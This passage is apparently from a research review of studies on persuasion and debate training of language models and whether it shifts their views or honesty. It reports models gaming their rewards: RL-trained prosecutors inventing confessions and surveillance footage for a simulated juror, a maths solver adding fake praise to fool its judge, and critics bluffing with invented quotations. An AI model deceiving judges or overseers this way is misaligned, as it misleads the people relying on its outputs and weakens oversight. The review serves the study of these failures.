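Chang and colleagues also tried to produce unprompted persuasion without changing any weights. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it writes, to push it towards a trait. They built lists for evil, flattery and making things up, and applied them at single layers and then across all layers. The steered models displayed the traits but did not reliably try to persuade more often. At single layers, the list for making things up raised the rate of persuasion attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, while most other rates fell slightly.

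They then built a list specifically for persuasion from 36 pairs of replies, in which one was an attempt to persuade and the other was not. The pairs came from the benchmark, which should have given this method an advantage, but the results were much the same.

Fine-tuning on evil replies had far larger effects (last column of the table). The rate on plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 82%. On benign facts it fell from 91% to 6%, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was arguing for falsehoods. But a model that agreed with a mistaken user would score just as low, so the result could reflect either lying or flattery.

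The contrast suggests that fine-tuning changes something these particular lists of numbers do not capture. The original benchmark gets models to persuade people with a prompt alone, so retraining is not necessary for persuasion.

### Persuasiveness and ideological bias

The experiment in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) gives little support to the paper's claim that persuasiveness is "a trainable property, orthogonal to the model's ideological biases". The claim suggests, roughly, that persuasion training improves a model's technique without changing its opinions.

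They started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had edited to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages:

1. **Conspiracy text.** The model learned to continue the titles of conspiracy web pages with the text of the page. Dalmiere and colleagues needed this stage because the edited model still refused their instruction to be persuasive.
2. **Persuasive arguments.** It then learned from the Anthropic collection, with a system prompt that told it to reply with a more persuasive version of the user's text.
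3. **Preference optimisation.** Finally it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved Anthropic's readers more than the other. The method was a relative of DPO.

Dalmiere and colleagues measured changes in people's attitudes. They recruited 835 Americans, who rated their agreement with statements on ten political issues, read a text on each issue and rated the statements again. Texts from the conspiracy-trained model moved readers by 0.10 points on average. Persuasive training raised this to 0.18, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added almost nothing. GPT-4, with a persuasive prompt and personal details about each reader, did no better than a single neutral sentence. That result conflicts with earlier research that Dalmiere and colleagues cite, which is some reason for caution about the other results. They also did not preregister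 the study.

The claim about ideological bias rests on the increase from 0.10 to 0.18, when a model already trained on conspiracy text became more persuasive. To show that ideological bias and persuasiveness are independent, the experiment would have needed persuasion-trained models with different starting biases, and a measure of each model's views before and after persuasion training. Every persuasion-trained model in the study had first been trained on conspiracy text. Persuasion training might have weakened, strengthened or not changed the model's conspiracy beliefs, and measuring readers' attitudes towards the penny or the Supreme Court would not show which.

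Dalmiere and colleagues asked their models some revealing questions, including who created COVID-19 and who secretly runs the world's governments. They used the answers to choose training settings, and a judge model marked each answer only as coherent or gibberish. After the persuasive training stages, the questions came with an instruction to rewrite the input more persuasively. They could learn something about drift in the models' views by asking the same questions without that instruction, before and after persuasive training, and scoring what the answers assert.

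## Experiments that reward models for persuading

Researchers can reward a model for how far its own arguments move an audience, instead of having it imitate persuasive text. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) found that this makes even small models considerably more persuasive. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that optimising models to win sales, votes and attention made them misaligned as a side effect. Only one of these experiments also included questions to the models outside the persuasive role.

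### A prosecutor with one side to argue

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models, to act as prosecutors in cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each of the 1,121 training cases has a short background and a list of evidence, which the prosecutor can see and the juror cannot. The model always argues for conviction (one-sided assignment) and has no opponent (consultancy). In the role prompt, the researchers tell the model to present whatever evidence most raises the chance of conviction, and add, "Be honest about what you present."

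The juror is a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After each of three speeches it reports a probability $\mu$ that the defendant is guilty, and the prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting belief, $\mu_3$ its belief after the third speech, and $r_f$ a score for using the right format. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the speeches are true. Training ran for 100 steps. A neutral juror started at 0.5, and a stubborn one started at 0.1 with instructions to discount mere rhetoric.

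On 100 cases held back for testing, training increased the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. This juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.1, so the trained prosecutors raised it to about 0.96 on average.

The speeches also became less honest. The same Qwen model that served as juror also checked each game for 11 strategies that Wei and colleagues count as misaligned, such as inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what probability to report. The number of these strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Against the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every game against that juror contained at least one, compared with 73% of games against the neutral juror.

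In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model had brought the juror to 45% after one speech. In its second speech, it cited a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera showing the defendants entering their house at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and the case predates surveillance cameras, since the court's records end in 1913.

After training, both models also made substantially more fabricated claims in two persuasion tasks that were not part of the training, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one task the model is a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and in the other it is a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. Both tasks still give the model a role and something to argue for, so it remains unclear whether the models would also fabricate more in ordinary conversation.

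The set-up made fabrication unusually likely to be rewarded. The juror was told that the evidence the prosecutor reveals "is always true", and had neither the case file nor an opposing speaker to check it against. In a debate, an opponent with the same file could at least point out that there was no confession. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games to see which of 42 strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strongest. Honest strategies such as logical appeal also did well, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

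These results fit the theoretical prediction that reinforcement learning spreads habits that are rewarded in every episode. Inventing evidence helps whether the charge is theft or forgery. But arguing for guilt was also rewarded in every episode, so the same theory predicts that the models might come to favour the prosecution, which would be drift in the ordinary sense.

### Recognising fabricated claims outside the trial

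A prosecutor that invents a confession might do so while still classifying it as false, or it might fail to notice that the confession is missing from the file. Wei and colleagues call the first case deception and the second hallucination. They tried to separate them as follows:

1. They took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from steps 0, 50 and 100 of training, and used the auditor to extract fabricated claims from each checkpoint's speeches to the stubborn juror.
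2. They showed each set of claims to all three checkpoints, so that the fully trained model also judged claims from before training, and the untrained model judged claims from the end of it.
3. They asked about each claim in two ways. The "direct ask" prompt gives the background and the evidence and asks whether the statement is a true, accurate fact about the case. The "in-role" prompt replays the trial up to the moment before the fabricated speech. The judge then interrupts with the same question, which the prosecutor must answer truthfully for the record.
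4. They counted an error whenever a checkpoint accepted a fabricated claim as true.

Later checkpoints made more errors, even when asked directly with a prompt that doesn't mention a prosecutor or a side. Every checkpoint was given the same claims and evidence, so only the change in weights can explain the difference. Of all the results from persuasion training, this is the closest to a test of whether learning in a role affects answers outside it.

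The models made more errors in role than when asked directly, so the trial context made recognition even worse. Any given checkpoint found fabrications from late in training easier to reject than early ones, perhaps because surveillance footage from a Victorian pub, for example, is easier to recognize as false than a slightly embellished witness statement. Later checkpoints were worse at recognizing fabrications, but their own fabrications were more obvious, so these two trends work against each other when a checkpoint judges its own latest claims. Both model sizes showed all three patterns.

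### Three explanations for the errors

Wei and colleagues conclude that training made the models worse at recognising fabrications. However, every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also make more errors, even if it could still distinguish genuine from invented evidence as well as before.

Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called $d'$. If $H$ is the share of genuine items that a model accepts and $F$ is the share of fabricated items it accepts, then

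$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The error rate in the Old Bailey test is $F$. The invented numbers below show why $F$ alone cannot settle the matter.

| | Accepts fabricated claims | Accepts genuine evidence | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| After training, readier to answer "true" | 40% | 92.3% | 1.68 |
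| After training, worse at telling them apart | 40% | 80% | 1.09 |

The published patterns rule out only the most extreme "true" habit, in which a model accepts everything, because such a model would not have rejected late fabrications more easily than early ones. A moderate lean towards "true" would still produce all three patterns, because the in-role prompt could strengthen the lean.

A third possible explanation, and the most important for drift, is that the model had come to favour conviction and so accepted incriminating claims more readily, while judging everything else as it did before. Most of the claims are presumably incriminating, since they came from prosecution speeches. One example comes from the trial of Francis Smith, charged with murdering Thomas Millwood in 1804, when rumours of a ghost were alarming Hammersmith. A relative of Millwood's testified that she had warned him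 about his white clothes. The claim that no one reported seeing a phantom that night would undercut a defence of mistaken identity.

This example has another problem. Under the auditor's instructions, statements about what is missing from the record, such as "no witness saw", do not count as fabrications, so the phantom claim should not be in the test. More generally, the auditor looks for claims that appear nowhere in the evidence, while the models have to judge whether a claim is true. A model that accepts a plausible detail from outside the file is wrong by the first standard but not necessarily by the second.

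Checking how the models judge genuine evidence would help to decide between the explanations. For a different experiment, Wei and colleagues built a suitable set of real items from the case files, paraphrases of those items, and copies with one checkable detail changed. The altered copies are especially useful because, like the real items, they are roughly 35 words long, whereas extracted fabrications average fewer than 10. If later checkpoints also accepted more of the real items, that would suggest they lean towards answering "true". If they accepted more altered copies but no more real items, they would have become worse at telling the two apart. The files also contain evidence that helps the defence, so a researcher could test for a lean towards conviction by comparing errors on items that help each side.

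The experiment would also need a control model, because 100 steps of reinforcement learning on any task with long speeches might make a small model check claims against a list less carefully.

### Facts of a case and opinions

Even a real loss of discernment would be different from a change of opinion. Under the direct ask, the model only has to compare the claim with evidence in the prompt. When a commuter asks whether congestion charges are a good idea, the prompt contains no such evidence, and the answer depends on how the model weighs traffic, fairness and cost. A model could become careless about checking evidence and still give the commuter the same answer as before, or it could turn against congestion charges while still checking evidence perfectly.

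The result is therefore mainly evidence about the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is one of the things advocacy training might damage. It is weaker evidence about the positions a model takes, because Wei and colleagues asked only about individual claims. A small addition to the experiment would have been to give each checkpoint a case and its evidence, with no role prompt, and ask how likely the defendant was to be guilty. If these estimates rose over training by more than a control model's, they would have drifted towards the side the model always argued.

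The test also doesn't show what the models internally represent as true, because it uses their answers to judge whether they recognise a fabrication, and an answer is a stated view. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Before its last speech in a forgery case, the trained 8B model listed evidence that would help, including "a bank record or receipt" to show that the fraud had succeeded. In the speech, it then presented bank records as fact. This looks more like filling a gap in the argument than misreading the file, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model produced its answer.

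### Remedies and what they cost

Wei and colleagues first added definitions of 31 legitimate strategies and 11 forbidden ones to the prompt. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 demonstration games with no misaligned strategies, written either by the model itself or by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. Both measures helped before reinforcement learning began. Once training again rewarded only the juror's change of belief, the models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although those fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's games used them somewhat less.

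Even the full list of rules could have little effect. One 4B model given the list wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid every forbidden strategy, including false claims, but its speech then introduced a threatening letter that was not in the evidence. The letter was dated 1 November 1849 and supposedly written a week before the assault, which took place only two days after that date, on 3 November.

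Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy the auditor found in a game, and trained for 200 steps.

| Remedy | When measured | Fewer misaligned strategies, 4B | Fewer misaligned strategies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
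| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalties | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalties | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Training with guidance and penalties produced smaller gains in persuasiveness. With these alone, training increased the juror's change of belief by only 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model. Without penalties, the rises to 0.86 were improvements of about 76% and 132%, though those models started from a simpler prompt. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations to the guidance and penalties raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%. Wei and colleagues judge the resulting balance between persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

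Penalties reduced coercive strategies, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than they reduced fabrication and distortion. This may be partly because the penalty depends only on whether a strategy appears in a game, so a model is penalized no more for inventing six witnesses than for inventing one. Training against an auditor could also teach a model to fool it, though a human check offers some reassurance. Reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in 30 games, including some from penalty-trained models.

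With their last remedy, Wei and colleagues tried to restore recognition directly. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the models to label statements about a case as true or false, using equal numbers of fabrications, real items, altered items and paraphrases. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, yet they used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as models without this training. Penalties reduced misconduct but did not significantly improve recognition.

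The loss of recognition was probably not the main cause of the misconduct, since repairing it changed so little. Developers therefore need to test both recognition and conduct, because a debate-trained model that can spot false claims might still assert them, and one that argues honestly might still have become worse at judging what it reads.

### Persuasion and accuracy with human audiences

All of these numbers depend on a simulated juror, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on people. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with a model prompted to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated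 at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. The first, which they call reward modelling, raised the average change in people's attitudes by 2.32 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The second, fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, had no significant effect on persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

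The method behind the first result did not train the model that talked to people, so the result does not show that persuasion training makes a model less truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their glossary that a separate model scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. Without the scoring model, Llama would answer exactly as before, so this method cannot change the views it later expresses. Only fine-tuning changed the speaking model's weights, and the fine-tuned model became more accurate. Many of the conversations it imitated probably came from GPT-4o, which may explain the improvement.

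A comparison of two GPT-4o releases does involve a change in the persuading model itself. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. But OpenAI has not published what it changed between them, so the comparison cannot show that training for persuasion caused the drop in accuracy.

The human results also cast doubt on how far the Old Bailey findings apply elsewhere. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and once the number of claims was accounted for, inaccurate ones had no additional persuasive effect. A model rewarded by human readers might therefore learn to make more claims, losing some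 accuracy as a by-product, rather than to invent confessions for a juror that has been told to believe them.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked accuracy only in conversations where the model was trying to persuade someone. They did not ask the fine-tuned and original Llama models the same factual questions without the instruction to persuade, so the rise of 4.89 points could come from a better way of arguing that the model uses only when told to persuade.

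## Debate training for oversight: what has been measured

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. In a debate, a model defends its answer against an informed opponent. If the answer is wrong, the opponent wins by finding the flaw, and the judge only has to check that the flaw is real.

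Debate training works for oversight only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In that case, the best way to win is usually to be right, so training a model to win should make its arguments more truthful. Otherwise, training rewards whatever fools the judge. One known weakness is that a debater on the wrong side can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short reply. Some researchers have sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, based on the hope that training to win will favor truthful arguments.

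Either way, the theory is about what happens inside the debate. It does not predict whether the commuter will get the same answer about congestion charges as before, and debate researchers have mostly not studied this.

### How each study assigns sides

Arnesen and colleagues assigned every side, while Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let both participants take whatever position they held. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the views of four models and then had them argue both for and against those views.

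| Study | Who picks the side | Trained a debater? | Closest measurement to a view outside the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | The experimenter; half the debaters get the wrong answer | Yes | Which answer the model prefers to defend, partway through training |
| Kenton and colleagues | The solver picks its answer; the critic's reward favours attack | Yes | Accuracy on new maths problems |
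| Elasky and colleagues | Each participant picks its own | No | Share of problems each model solves alone |
| Carro and colleagues | Sometimes the model, sometimes the experimenter | No | Stances on 145 subjective questions, before the debates |

None of the four papers, including their appendices, reports testing a model's own views before and after debate training. Elasky et al. and Carro et al. did not train any models, so they had no before and after to compare. The other two studies trained debaters, and each included one measurement relevant to drift in a model's views.

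### Debaters who must defend a wrong answer

In the reading debates run by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge received the speeches but not the short story. A tool marked each quotation in the speeches as genuine or not. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first fine-tuned on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. The training did not reward debaters for helping the judge answer correctly. Training also made consultants more convincing, raising the share the judge believed from 36% to about half. But the judge became no more accurate with consultants, as would be expected if they had improved equally at defending right and wrong answers.

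Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies. Much of this gap comes from hearing both sides. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, were also as useful to the judge as two-turn debates, so these models were probably not winning through skilful rebuttal.

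The two kinds of training produced different habits. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the debaters that had only imitated transcripts. The consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The debaters' success also carried over to an ordinary GPT-4o judge, which they had not trained against. Their win rates with that judge and with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, so they seem to have learned what works on one particular judge.

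Both sides of a question share these habits, so balanced assignment would not cancel them. If they carried over to ordinary conversation, the commuter would be better off with a model that had learned to cite evidence than with one that had learned to repeat itself. Arnesen and colleagues analysed only speeches, so it is unknown whether the habits carry over.

The researchers came closest to testing the model's views in an appendix. To sort questions into easy and hard, they let the model choose which of two answers to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did this only once, after the model had learned to imitate debate transcripts and before preference optimisation. They could easily have run the same test on the original Llama and the final debater. A drop in the figure might mean that producing thousands of speeches for wrong answers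 had made the model worse at recognising the right ones.

Even then, the figure would be an imperfect measure of a stated view, because a model that picks a side to defend may pick the one it expects to win with. Arnesen and colleagues caution that they trained the model to defend a given answer, not to find the right one.

### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model plays both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, and each role supplies about half of each training batch. After both have written, the judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes for her, and Bob's is $1-r$.

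They compared this with training the solver alone against the same judge, and with training it on verified rewards, which come from an answer key.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, judged by the weaker model | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, verified rewards | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The gain is small, and the statistical analysis overstates its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued instead of falling. This matters more in practice than the 2-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

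The solver trained alone learned to persuade the judge to agree with it. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the solver must count the possible orders in which the letters could be typed after lunch. It answered 128 because it overlooked that the last letter might already be typed or might arrive later in the afternoon. It then added favorable reviews from imaginary people to its solution, including a Bob who "can't find flaws" and a judge who finds the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained commentary of this kind. The solver trained with a real critic did not develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

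In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques that exceeded a set limit, testing limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and began to use bold type. The limits also leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will by default teach models to exploit the judge.

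### When the prompt and the reward disagree

One of the critic's two prompts, "Honest Broker", instructs it to put truth ahead of winning and to confirm a correct solution. The other, "Incentive-Aligned", instructs it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution is right. If it can't find an error, it should direct the judge to the step that most deserves attention.

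The reward was $1-r$ under both prompts, and the critic ended up behaving the same way with each. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, and instead quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex.

This complicates the theoretical case against drift, which assumes that the role prompt already explains the one-sided speech. That assumption fits a critic told to attack, but if the prompt asks for honesty, training has to produce the attacks some other way, which could be through a more general disposition. By the logic of inoculation prompting, openly telling a critic to attack may therefore be safer than asking it to be fair and then rewarding it for being unfair. Kenton and colleagues did not test either critic outside the debate, so this remains a guess.

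Training could also override a dishonest instruction. In the prompted-misalignment experiment, the solver's prompt told it to work out the correct answer in private, then hide a subtle mistake in its solution that made the final answer wrong. The solver complied at first, though sometimes clumsily, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started far below normal but recovered to a similar peak as the solver learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this was the easier way to win.

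In both cases the behaviour followed the reward, whatever the prompt said. The reward favoured correct answers from the solver and objections from the critic. The experiment is a mild test, though, because a bad instruction is easier to unlearn than bad behaviour that earlier training has built into the weights.

### What solver accuracy reveals about drift

This model spent half its practice arguing against solutions, many of them correct, yet its peak accuracy as a solver was higher than that of a model that never criticised solutions. Since the same weights do both jobs, this suggests that practising criticism did not make the model generally worse at mathematics.

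In runs with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason at length before voting, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. In one run, Kenton and colleagues also told both players to mislead the judge, and the critic kept making up arithmetic errors throughout training. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. The same weights can evidently learn to make false claims about mathematics in one role while learning to get the mathematics right in another.

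That is the best evidence from debate training that bad habits can stay inside a role, but it is indirect. The run also trained the solver, so half of every batch rewarded convincing solutions and could undo any damage from training the critic. A model trained only to argue would not get this correction. A critic also makes the judge more reliable, which helps the solver learn, and this benefit could hide some harm. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other. Giving the critic separate weights would show how much they interfere, but it would take twice the memory.

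In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic by itself on solutions from a frozen model. One version rewarded the critic for classifying each solution correctly, and the other for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify well but was slow to learn to convince. Testing the trained critic on new problems would have shown whether critic training alone made it less accurate at solving them, but they report only its rewards as a critic.

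The setting also differs from the default context because Alice's prompt includes a warning that an opponent will scrutinise the solution and that a less capable judge must be able to follow it. A model might solve problems more carefully with that warning than without it.

The accuracy figure measures only whether final answers match the key, so it doesn't show whether training changed the solver's opinions. Training pushed the solver towards correct answers when the judge could recognise them, but nothing in the run pushed its view of congestion charges in any particular direction. That view, or the tone of its advice, could have changed a good deal without affecting any maths answer. For example, a model with extensive practice at finding fault might still be excellent at algebra but respond to the commuter's plan to cycle to work with a list of objections.

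### Debaters who defend only what they hold

Elasky and colleagues do not assign sides. In their proposer–critic debate, a proposer writes an answer and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. Neither can change position during the debate, and both can win. Elasky and colleagues contrast this with "forced false advocacy", their term for making a model defend an answer it would not endorse.

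Letting a model choose its side is attractive for limiting drift mainly because the model is never trained to argue against its own view. In the earlier worked example, balanced debates weakened the model's view of congestion charges because arguing the side it disfavoured produced larger errors. Those errors would not arise if the model always argued the side it favoured.

A model free to choose its side could still drift, becoming more confident in its view without changing which side it favours. In the same worked example, each debate in which the model argued for the charges would raise its log-odds of agreeing with them, so a model that began 73% in favour would become surer. This follows from the toy formula and has no experimental support so far.

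The problem for oversight is that the judge may hear no opposing case. If both participants favour congestion charges, nobody argues against them. The same can happen when both are wrong about a factual question. In a pilot debate about an olympiad problem on handing out candies, the proposer argued that the answer was 300, which was wrong, and the critic declared the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. In the main experiments, too, critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, and less often by fabricating objections.

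Debate can help a judge even when the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Compared with a consultant that defended its own answer, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In one of the three, the gain fell to about 7 points when they simplified the judge's prompt.

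Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, one of the two judges, the share of correct verdicts that included its own check fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later write-up by the same group that adds a mathematics setting, describes the condition more simply as a minimum level of judge capability.

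Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so their results cannot show whether a model allowed to choose its position would still choose freely after training. The Honest Broker result suggests that it may not. That critic was also nominally free to agree, but agreeing reduced its reward, and it stopped agreeing. A trained version of proposer–critic debate would need to reward the critic for reaching the right verdict instead of for defeating the proposer. A hint that this could lower accuracy somewhat comes from Kenton and colleagues, who mention, without further details, that preliminary debates which allowed draws, and so did not force one player to lose, did no better than training the solver alone.

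Almost all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later speeches left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. If the same held in training, developers could drop those speeches and give the model less persuasive text to learn from. However, Elasky and colleagues warn that speeches with no effect on a verdict may still be valuable for training.

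### Arguing for and against a prior belief

Unlike most debate researchers, Carro and colleagues asked the models for their own views before the debates. Their questions were mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They told each model to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words and not to give a neutral reply. They asked each question several times and counted the most common answer as the model's belief. The models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

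They then let a model choose which side to argue, after describing a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. A model that put professional duty above revenge, for instance, might face a judge with a taste for vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that would suit the judge. With no description of the judge, they rarely switched. (The description was only for the debaters. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective.)

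The switching happened with no change in weights, so it isn't drift. It does show that the side a model chooses when trying to persuade someone is a poor guide to its stated view. A researcher measuring drift should therefore ask a debate-trained model for its view directly, with no judge involved, rather than ask which side it would like to defend.

All four models won less often when they argued against their beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing which side the model believed, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, but say it is unclear how far this applies to models.

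The judge's own preferences might also explain the lower win rate. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it, in about 78% of verdicts in consultancy and 85% in debate. Most chatbots would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, a debater arguing for what it believed would usually be arguing for the side the judge already favoured. Its arguments might be no more persuasive than those it made against its beliefs, which would fit with GPT-5's ratings.

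If a model wins more often on the side it already believes, an algorithm that reinforces speeches according to their raw scores would strengthen speeches for that side and weaken speeches for the other, even if the model argued both sides equally often. Anthropic's early experiment with Claude 2 used this kind of algorithm. The preference optimisation that Arnesen and colleagues used avoids the problem because it compares two speeches for the same side.

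Carro and colleagues did not repeat their belief questions after the debates, but the same questions could be asked before and after training a model that does undergo debate training. They would probably underestimate drift, because the rewording check had already removed the views that changed with the phrasing, the ones training could most easily move. Banning neutral replies would also hide the change in a model that used to weigh both sides of congestion charges and now argues for one.

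## Experiments that train models on one-sided content

None of the debate studies compared a model's own opinions before and after training. Researchers who study political slant have made that comparison using simpler training data, which pairs ordinary questions with answers that lean one way. These experiments don't assign the model a side, so they show how one-sided text affects a model's views when nothing in the prompt explains the slant.

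### Early partisan fine-tuning

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) noticed that simulated Republicans and Democrats drifted towards the underlying model's own opinions as they debated. To test whether those opinions caused the drift, the researchers changed them. They gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, a Republican persona, collected 20 answers to each of 100 neutrally worded political questions, and fine-tuned the model on the 2,000 answers.

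An agent described only as "You are an American" was used to measure the model's own leaning. At the end of a debate about racism, the original agent rated the seriousness of the problem at 8.4 out of 10. After fine-tuning, the rating was 5.1 with the smallest adapter, 1.9 with the largest, and 0.4 in a version with an added DPO stage. The largest adapter also damaged the model's general knowledge, lowering its score on a standard test from 59.0 to 48.6. Training on Democratic answers moved opinions in the opposite direction or barely changed them.

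Mistral wrote those answers because a prompt had told it to be a Republican. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe training on the answers but don't mention keeping the persona in the training prompts. If they left it out, the model learned to express the role's views as its own. But the ratings came after several rounds of debate, so they don't cleanly measure the views the model expresses by default.

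In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on partisan answers about one topic also shifted its answers about others. A thousand partisan answers about gender shifted Llama-2-7B on other topics even when the researchers mixed them with about 50 times as many ordinary examples, though they had deliberately made the partisan answers strongly slanted.

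### Economics from the right, the left and the middle

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether respectable, factually defensible text has the same effect. They had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions, without naming any party or politician. On the best tax base, for example, Claude argued for taxing consumption in the right-leaning answer and for taxing capital income and wealth in the left-leaning one. In the balanced answer, it weighed efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. The training examples contained only the questions and answers, with no description of the viewpoint.

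They then asked each copy about subjects far from economics. A judge model scored the political lean of every response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt $p$ and a subject $k$, the shift is

$$\text{shift}_k(p) = s_k^{\text{after}}(p) - s_k^{\text{before}}(p)$$

where each $s$ is an average score over repeated responses, after and before fine-tuning. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs clearly from zero. Amplification is how far the shift exceeds the one that appears when the original model merely sees five of the training answers in its prompt.

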